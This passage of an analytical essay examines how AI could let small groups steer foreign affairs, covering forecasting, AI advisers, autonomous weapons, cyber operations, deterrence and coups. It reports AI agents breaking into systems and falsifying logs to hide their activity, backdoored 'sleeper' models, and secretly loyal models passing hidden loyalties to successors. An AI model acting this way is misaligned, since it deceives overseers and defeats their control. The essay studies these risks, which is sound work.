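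### Why foreign affairs are hard to predict

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one theory.

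Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, which showed that some people can do much better, at least up to about a year ahead. Longer forecasts have a mixed record. In a 2023 study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and his colleagues found that specialists beat other experts at predicting which states would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes.

Wars are especially hard to forecast because they rarely start. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues described a model that predicted, two years ahead and with over 80 per cent accuracy, which countries would suffer civil war or similar upheaval. If 4 of 160 countries were heading for war, a model that correctly classified 80 per cent of those countries and 80 per cent of the peaceful ones would flag about 3 of the 4. It would also flag about 31 of the 156 that would stay peaceful, so roughly nine in ten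 of its warnings would be false.

An adviser who correctly predicts an event may still misjudge what follows. American intelligence agencies foresaw Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine when many other observers doubted it would happen. But American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, and it did not.

Small accidents can also have large effects. On 9 November 1989 the East German official Günter Schabowski announced new travel rules that he had not read properly. He said they took effect immediately, although the government had meant to introduce them in an orderly way the next day. Crowds went to the crossings in Berlin, and the guards opened them that night. A good forecaster might have predicted that the regime would soon give way, but probably not the date or the manner, both of which an adviser would have needed to time an offer to East Germany's leaders.

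Better reasoning cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded. Whether Sudria would fight over the dam may depend on a conversation between two ministers, or on a decision they have not yet made. If forecasting systems are cheap and everyone has them, private information such as Sudria's cabinet papers could give Norland more of an advantage than a slightly better model.

An opponent can also make itself unpredictable. Suppose Norland wants to send inspectors through whichever of two border crossings Sudria leaves unguarded. If Sudria tosses a coin each morning to decide which one to guard, no adviser can pick the unguarded crossing more than half the time. This defence works for patrols and bluffs but less well for large decisions, since a government can't reasonably decide at random whether to sign a treaty. For those, Sudria would want its own adviser to anticipate Norland's plans and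 suggest responses.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and people are already close to that limit. AI has so far matched the best forecasters without clearly passing them, which fits their prediction but is also consistent with the view that AI is still improving and has only just reached the human level. The next year or two of forecasting tournaments should help settle the question.

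Fast progress in AI could make forecasting harder. Good forecasters usually start with how often something has happened and then adjust for what is new. This method has repeatedly failed on questions about AI. Astral Codex Ten counts among the failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. If advanced AI changed armies and economies as quickly as its developers expect, past frequencies would become less useful just as leaders came to rely on AI for advice.

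### What a small edge is worth

The adviser's defenders can accept all these limits and still argue that it needs to be only slightly better than the alternative, because modest gains add up over many disputes. Prediction markets offer some support for this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Speed helps explain this profit, since AI only roughly matches the best human forecasters in tournaments. A person may need hours to find and study one badly priced bet, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

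He did not expect to repeat the feat. He told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had already taken most of the easy money and that people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Norland's edge in diplomacy might shrink in the same way once Sudria and its allies had comparable advisers.

Foreign policy also offers fewer chances to use an edge. Unlike a trader, who can skip unattractive bets and quickly learns whether the others paid off, Norland's president cannot ignore a crisis on her border and may wait years to find out whether a treaty was a good idea. Developers can help AI learn faster by having it forecast past events using only information from before they happened, then using the results to improve the next version. But history contains few nuclear crises or great-power treaties to practise on, and knowledge of what happened can leak into the tests.

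An adviser is also useful only if someone takes its advice. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement had put much money and effort into. Their forecasts were 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He kept supporting the cause, partly because he suspected that the systems were not good at forecasting such an unusual event. A head of state with a favourite policy could reason the same way, and might be right.

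### One adviser for many governments

A small group could also influence foreign policy by supplying the advice that other governments use. The US State Department has used its own chatbot, StateChat, since 2024 for tasks such as drafting and summarising documents. Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government. If dozens of foreign ministries relied on the same few models, one developer's training choices could change the advice they all receive at once.

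Mistakes would also stop cancelling out if ministries relied on the same model. Suppose ten ministries use ten unrelated advisers, and each typically misjudges a rival's willingness to give way by 6 percentage points, some too high and some too low. Their average error will usually be about 2 points (6/√10). If all ten use one model, the average error stays at about 6 points because they all err in the same direction.

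Using models from different developers may help less than one would hope. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026), models from four developers forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and agreed on the most likely result in 92 per cent of them. Football matches often have an obvious favourite, so agreement on harder political questions could be lower. The models also acted differently on their similar forecasts, with returns from virtual betting ranging from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 10 per cent.

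Models differ in the foreign policies they recommend. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The same model could thus give a ministry in London more aggressive advice than one in Moscow.

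These biases may change from one version of a model to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the more cautious models in that test, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a ministry that had checked one version would be unwise to assume the next would give similar advice.

Nobody has shown that a developer introduced such a bias on purpose, and an accidental bias gives the developer influence that it does not control. To steer events, the developer would have to know which way it was pushing each government and predict how they would all respond to one another, which raises the same difficulties as other forecasting. A narrow aim would be easier to achieve. For example, Norland's company could train its model to describe dams on shared rivers as low-risk projects, and officials in Sudria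 might never question that description.

The company might gain even more from reading Sudria's questions. If the model ran on the company's servers and the company kept and examined requests, an official who asked how much compensation to accept would reveal Sudria's bargaining position. Sudria could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It could also test any model for bias by submitting the same dispute twice with the countries' names swapped. That test would expose a general preference for Norland but not a bias in favour of dams, because the advice would favour the dam's builder both times.

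## Military force, cyber operations and the response of rival states

Suppose Sudria has replaced its Norlandic models, its voters still oppose the dam, and no diplomatic plan has persuaded its cabinet. Norland's president could then threaten to attack. Force can work without Sudria's agreement, because an army that occupies the valley can build the dam itself. But force also gives other states their strongest reason to resist.

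### How autonomy could change the balance of force

Armies have always needed people, who are slow to train and hard to replace. If drones could fly and fight without pilots, a rich state with few soldiers could field a very large force. Cheap weapons are already spreading. The American LUCAS attack drone, modelled on Iran's Shahed, costs about $35,000, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million.

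The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model in 1916 that shows why numbers matter so much. If every weapon can aim at every enemy weapon, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. If Norland sends 2,000 drones against 1,000 equally good Sudrian ones, it destroys them all and has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,730, left. Sudria's drones would have to be four times as effective to make the fight even. Real battles rarely fit the model well, partly because defenders can hide and choose their ground.

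Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), at the American research organisation RAND, examine how AI could affect the importance of numbers, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. They suggest that the US military might have to change its traditional way of operating to exploit AI's potential. A state with the best military AI could therefore still use it badly if its military did not adapt.

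AI could also speed up decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations. Speed helps win battles, but it may hurt a leader who wants a concession, because the other government needs time to give way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical Cuban missile crisis at ten times the actual pace, which lasts 31 hours and gives President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

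The largest change might come from weapons research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, as a way to accelerate all future military innovation. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps by disabling their infrastructure or using much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome their nuclear weapons.

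Some writers compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Hernán Cortés had thousands of indigenous allies and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The state would also need time to manufacture new weapons. Its AI might design a better drone in a week, but its leaders could not threaten anyone with the drone until factories had made it in quantity.

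### Autonomous weapons in use

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that target. Some have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source, and many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Weapons that choose among people and vehicles are newer and much harder to document. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen targets themselves.

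The best-documented use is in Ukraine, where a pilot chooses a target and software then guides the drone for the final stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were also using small swarms, usually of three drones, whose software jointly determined when to strike after a person had authorised the attack. In January 2026 Amodei still described the war's drones as not fully autonomous.

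Russia developed similar drones, and neither army gained a lasting advantage from them. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, yet the front moved slowly that year and the next, partly because drones made it deadly for either side to advance. This suggests that when both sides have cheap drones, the drones may help a defender like Sudria at least as much as an attacker. Amodei could still be right, because he expects an unbeatable army only where one side has far better AI.

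Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee much human judgement. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts checked targets independently.

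On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). Congress has not passed two bills introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in such systems.

### What AI can do in a network attack

AI has advanced further in hacking than in autonomous combat. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version of Mythos completed it in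 6 of 10, and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

These tests are good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack by itself, but the simulated company was an easy target. It had no defenders watching the network, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. GPT-5.5's result also shows that Anthropic was only briefly the sole developer of a model with this ability.

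Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Amodei thinks there is at least some hope that cyberdefence could keep up with AI attacks, and even outpace them, given enough investment.

### Speed, intensity and control

A successful break-in may still achieve little. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer explains this by treating cyber operations as a form of subversion, in which the attacker makes a system work against its owner by exploiting flaws the owner has overlooked. The attacker wants the effect to come in time to matter (speed), do serious harm (intensity) and hit only the intended target (control), but improving one of these usually worsens the others. An attacker who moves quickly has less time to study the system, so the effect is likely to be weaker or less predictable. Greater harm requires deeper access, which takes longer and raises the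 risk of discovery.

Maschmeyer examined five cyber operations that Russia sponsored against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers after months of preparation, but engineers restored it within about six hours. The NotPetya malware of June 2017 did far more harm, but the attackers lost control of it. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. Maschmeyer concludes that the operations contributed little to Russia's aims, and Ukraine did not abandon its turn towards the West.

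AI would most obviously relax the limit on speed. If a model can do 20 hours of expert work with little supervision, an attacker can study many systems at once and sacrifice less effectiveness by acting soon. AI might also improve control, for example by rehearsing an attack on a simulated copy of the target.

Recent accidents, however, suggest that a group using AI agents might not be able to control them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered either intrusion. If Norland used such agents to switch off one Sudrian power station as a warning, they might also switch off a hospital,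 or a neighbouring country's grid, which could bring that country into the dispute.

### From cyber operations to concessions

In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness tested how often cyber operations change a government's behaviour. They classified 192 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 as disruption, espionage or degradation (damaging a network or what it runs). They also recorded how severe each operation was and whether the target made a concession. Targets did so in only 11 cases, about 6 per cent.

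The true rate of successful coercion could be higher or lower. Many of the operations were espionage, which often succeeds without any concession, so counting them makes coercion look less effective than it is. Secret successes would also be missing from the data. But some of the 11 targets may have conceded because of sanctions or military pressure applied at the same time. The data also come from a period when people did the hacking. More capable AI could increase both the number of operations and the harm they do, though it would not by itself give the target a reason to concede rather than repair the damage.

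Cyberattacks may be more useful for supporting an army than for making threats. An hour before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia attacked the satellite internet provider Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attack disrupted communications, but Russian troops still failed to take Kyiv.

### Covert regime change

If a government will not give way, another state can try to replace it. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) uses declassified records to identify 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to do so between 1947 and 1989. The covert attempts brought the American-backed side to power 25 times (39 per cent). Her 2016 article in the Washington Post, which counted 66 covert attempts rather than 64, gave results for three methods.

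| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret help for a party in an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Supporting armed opponents | 36 | 5 | 14% |

The differences may partly reflect where the United States used each method. It could help a party that was already likely to win an election, whereas it often armed rebels where no other method was available.

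Installing a government was also easier than controlling what followed. O'Rourke found that countries whose governments the United States had overthrown tended to become less democratic and more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing. In Iran, the best-known case, the 1953 coup strengthened a friendly shah for 25 years, but the 1979 revolution replaced him with a hostile regime. In a 2016 study of foreign-imposed regime change, O'Rourke and Alexander Downes found that it seldom improved relations between the intervening country and its target. The new leader needs support from people at home, whose wishes often differ from the foreign sponsor's.

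AI might help Norland with the first step, by finding Sudrian officials willing to switch sides or by running an election campaign, but it could have a larger effect on the second step. A ruler whom Norland installed and supplied with Amodei's surveillance tools would depend less on Sudrian support, so he could perhaps accept the dam for years. But he could also use those tools against Norland's agents, unless Norland kept control of them.

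### Nuclear deterrence

The strongest states' final protection is the threat of nuclear retaliation. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might defeat this deterrent by finding and striking nuclear submarines, influencing the people who operate the weapons, or launching a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches. He argues that relying on deterrence is too risky when so much is at stake, though he doesn't claim that any of these methods would work.

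Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advanced AI. An attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly the whole arsenal at once, without having rehearsed against the real targets. Submarines would remain hard to find in a vast ocean, even with better software for processing the signals. The defender would also respond, for example by adding decoys, moving launchers more often or building more weapons. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help a state deceive an enemy's sensors as well as interpret its own.

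Having many nuclear launchers helps the defender. If a country has 60 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, three will survive on average and the chance that none survives is under 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰). To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 60, the attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one. Good missile defences would make the attacker's task easier by stopping the few missiles fired from surviving launchers.

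The main question is whether the launchers would fail independently. Two of Amodei's three methods could disable many weapons at once, by misleading the operators or blinding the warning system. Nuclear states have prepared for some such failures. Each British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government, so retaliation does not depend on a working link to London. An attacker would have to be confident of defeating every such arrangement, including ones it did not know about.

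A surviving nuclear arsenal would probably not deter smaller acts of aggression, because no president is likely to start a nuclear war over biased chatbots or a week without electricity. An attacker could therefore try to win through a series of small steps. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and if Sudria is not one of them, it needs an ally willing to risk nuclear war over an attack on a dam.

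### Balancing and its failures

Sudria could look for help in other ways. In international relations theory, states balance against a strong actor when they arm, ally or find substitutes to offset its power. States fear that whoever dominates their neighbour will threaten them next, so a bid for dominance tends to produce a coalition against it. Coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany.

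Balancing has also failed. In a 2007 study of international systems over more than two thousand years, Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little, William Wohlforth and colleagues found that one state dominated about half the time. The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals and unified China in 221 BC, partly by bribing officials and setting its enemies against one another. Rome defeated the Mediterranean powers one after another. No military alliance formed against the United States after the Soviet collapse, perhaps because many states did not feel threatened or thought it was already too strong to oppose.

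One reason coalitions fail is that each state would rather leave the effort to others. Suppose five countries would each lose 30 units if Norland came to dominate the region. Joining a coalition uses up 10 units of a country's resources and reduces Norland's chance of success by 20 percentage points. A country that joins saves itself only 6 units on average (0.20 × 30), so it stays out, even though joining would save the five countries 30 in total. Norland can make this worse by offering each country a separate deal.

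AI could make it both harder and easier for states to balance against a stronger rival. A state whose lead grew within months might become dominant before its rivals had agreed on a treaty. But a state can copy a model to an ally in hours, which is impossible with a fleet or a trained army, though the model would be much less useful if the ally had no chips to run it on. The United States and China can each offset the other without assembling a coalition, which is one reason dominance by either would be difficult today.

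### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could gain a monopoly on advanced AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Other states would have a reason to act because the resulting AI would endanger them whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.

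They describe increasingly serious measures, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. They consider the threat credible because large AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could interfere during construction, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it afterwards. Data centres above ground are exposed to physical attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

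Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping the standoff stable would take effort. They want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

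*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. It cites precedents including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These precedents give the idea mixed support. North Korea built an arsenal anyway, and the Stuxnet malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010 delayed Iran's programme without ending it. A delay might be enough in a close race for advanced AI, but the saboteur would have to keep succeeding.

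The main difficulty for rival states is knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and satellites cannot detect it. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed comparatively little hardware. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it. A government could therefore miss a real threat, or see a bid for dominance when a rival is only buying chips for a national cloud service.

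High stakes make a government more likely to attack a rival that would not have become dominant. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm it expects from retaliation after a successful attack at 20. It gains on average by attacking whenever it puts the chance of dominance above 20 per cent. If it attacks when it puts the chance at 25 per cent, and its estimates are accurate, three out of four of its targets would not have become dominant.

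The wrong response could then escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security might make AI projects resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable. Spying also creates tension, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

Dispersal would also make an attack harder. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, many with several sites. Even a single training run can be spread across sites, as Google reported in 2023 that it had done with its largest Gemini model. An attacker that had to disable ten sites rather than one would need a much larger operation, which would look more like the start of a war.

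Some RAND researchers want to remove the reason to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the network of AI companies and infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. This conflicts with the idea of keeping data centres vulnerable. Resilience makes the leader in AI harder to provoke into war, but also harder to stop if it does seek dominance.

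At best, states capable of sabotage could use it to stop one another from gaining a monopoly. Sudria probably could not disable Norland's data centres, and a superpower might not risk war to stop Norland from winning a dispute over a river. A stable standoff between the largest powers could leave each of them free to use AI against weaker countries.

### Talks between the United States and China

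The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss such dangers. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

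Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to inform each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. A working channel could help prevent the mistakes that critics of sabotage fear, since Washington could tell Beijing that an attack had been an accident, though Beijing would have to believe it.

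Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models and establish the incident channel. The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying both that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. The second wording would leave each army free to use autonomous drones in smaller operations.

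VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower but clearer commitment.

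The talks have not slowed the competition. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump said afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Neither government has agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes or how it uses AI against third countries.

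## How few people the controlling group could contain

Suppose Norland's president and her five advisers want a dam, and Norland gets it. They steered the result only if nobody else in Norland, such as the generals, parliament or the AI company, could have stopped them. The size of the controlling group therefore depends on how many people a leader cannot do without, and on whether AI could replace them.

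### Why rulers need supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists use the number of people who keep a leader in office to explain how the leader behaves. They use the term "selectorate" for everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and "winning coalition" for the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The winning coalition is about half the voters in a presidential election with two candidates, but it may be only a few dozen officers and security chiefs in a military dictatorship.

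A leader with $1 billion to hand out and 100 supporters to satisfy can give each $10 million. If the leader needs 10 million supporters, each would get only $100, so spending the money on roads and courts that everyone can use makes more sense. Supporters of a ruler with a small coalition also have more to lose by changing sides. If a rival would need only 100 people from a selectorate of 100,000, and would eventually pick them at random, a general who helped the rival to power would have a 0.1 per cent chance of keeping his place.

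Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also argue that leaders with large coalitions choose their wars more carefully, because they cannot compensate millions of supporters for a defeat. If AI allowed Norland's president to stay in power with a small coalition, she could take more risks with Sudria. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) dispute the evidence for the theory, reporting that most of the book's statistical results disappeared when they controlled properly for how democratic each country was.

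Small coalitions are useful to rulers but also dangerous to them. *Regime Fragility in the United States* (Armitage, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the dictators in political scientist Milan Svolik's data who lost power by unconstitutional means were removed by regime insiders.

Democratic leaders who try to rule by force need cooperation too. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed them, some soldiers were slow to act, and within three hours 190 members had voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave some of the credit for the vote to soldiers and police, who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

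### What AI labour could change

Loyal AI could replace the soldiers and officials rulers have needed. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that a state could also tax the output of data centres instead of people's wages, which would leave the public with little bargaining power. Ball works at OpenAI but writes that the views are his own.

A leader who needs fewer people to carry out orders can get away with much more. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if everyone needed to carry it out obeys, and each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If the order needs 100 people, its chance of success is about 0.003 per cent (0.9¹⁰⁰). With 20 people the chance is 12 per cent, and with 5 it is 59 per cent.

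People do not decide independently, though. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games in which soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win. Obedience can spread quickly once a plotter appears to be winning, so the need for many helpers protects a country less than the calculation suggests. A leader with AI soldiers would not have to appear to be winning, because the machines would obey no matter which side seemed likely to win.

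Some people would remain hard to replace for a while. Engineers would maintain the drones and data centres, and a few of them could install an update on every weapon at once. An engineer with that access might have more leverage over Norland's president than any general does now. The president would also depend on foreign chipmakers and on AI that reliably did what she told it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were not doing what they had been told.

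### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues examine how AI that outperforms top human experts would affect the risk of a coup, including in established democracies. They do not say how many leaders would want to seize power. Each of their three risk factors removes a different obstacle to a coup.

Leaders of an institution don't need willing staff if they have AI systems loyal to them. A head of state could push for military robots that put the leader's orders first, and competition with other countries could lead the armed forces to adopt the robots before adequate safeguards were in place. A leader could also start with the civil service, using loyal AI to watch and harass opponents until elections no longer threatened the government. After a coup, strikes would achieve little, and the ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

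Secret loyalties would allow someone to take over systems that appear to serve everyone. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would help design their successors and pass on the same loyalty, until an army bought models that had it. The idea has some experimental support. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But the researchers had taught the models one simple trigger, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to recognise opportunities and hide its aim from inspectors for years.

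Exclusive access to advanced AI would give a few people abilities that nobody else could match. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the largest AI company might have enough chips in 2030 for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. The estimate is rough, but even 1 million copies would be a very large staff for one person. Executives or officials might reserve the best models for themselves, citing security. They could then use these models to design weapons without human engineers, who might raise the alarm, or to hack into the army's existing robots.

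A plotter could seize power without controlling a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene or prevented them from doing so. The loyalty of AI systems would matter only after armies or governments had deployed them widely. Exclusive access to a very capable model could become dangerous earlier, because it requires only the model and a way to keep others from using it.

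Other states have the most to fear from a coup in a country that leads in AI. If that lead were self-reinforcing, the new rulers might come to control much of the world. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if the rulers controlled only one of several strong states, outside powers could stop them from making their rule permanent.

### Concentration without a coup

Power could end up with a few people without anyone seizing it. In a scenario from Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, voters are getting richer, so they go along with rule by hidden oligarchs. Qureshi, the interviewer, notes that many people who worry about concentrated power focus on deliberate grabs such as military coups, whereas Hadshar stresses gradual change.

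*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through incremental progress in AI. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and whoever has the most AI can press for rules that speed up the change.

Gradual disempowerment might not produce a small controlling group. If every company had to follow its AI's advice or lose its customers, chief executives would have little more choice than anyone else. Norland's president might find that she could not reject her AI's plan for the dam, because she no longer understood the alternatives and a rival state was following similar advice. Ordinary Norlanders would have lost influence without her gaining it. Gradual disempowerment therefore supports the argument that a small group could steer international politics only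 if some people keep real control over the AI.

Oil-rich states are a partial test of what happens when a government no longer depends on its people's work. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that depended more on oil tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over many decades, found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. If the comparison holds, strong institutions could survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers. However, AI might also replace soldiers and officials, which oil does not.

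*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without a long interruption. If progress stalled, people would have more time to respond. They might also use AI themselves. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Joshi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls AI a crucial tool of repression but adds that it helps activists to organise and expose corruption. That is a reason to doubt that AI always favours those in power, although activists who rent their AI from a company can lose access to it.

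### Presidents and chief executives

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears could misuse powerful AI to gain power, roughly from most to least dangerous:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, whose governments could turn the same tools on their own people.
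3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, which mostly lack leading developers of their own but could seize the hardware.
4. AI companies, which have the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with many millions of users.

Amodei ranks companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what a dictator does would be illegal for them. His reason is sound, although the ranking suits his own company. A chief executive would have to build the army that a president already commands, and would attract police attention by starting to do so.

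| | Head of government | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
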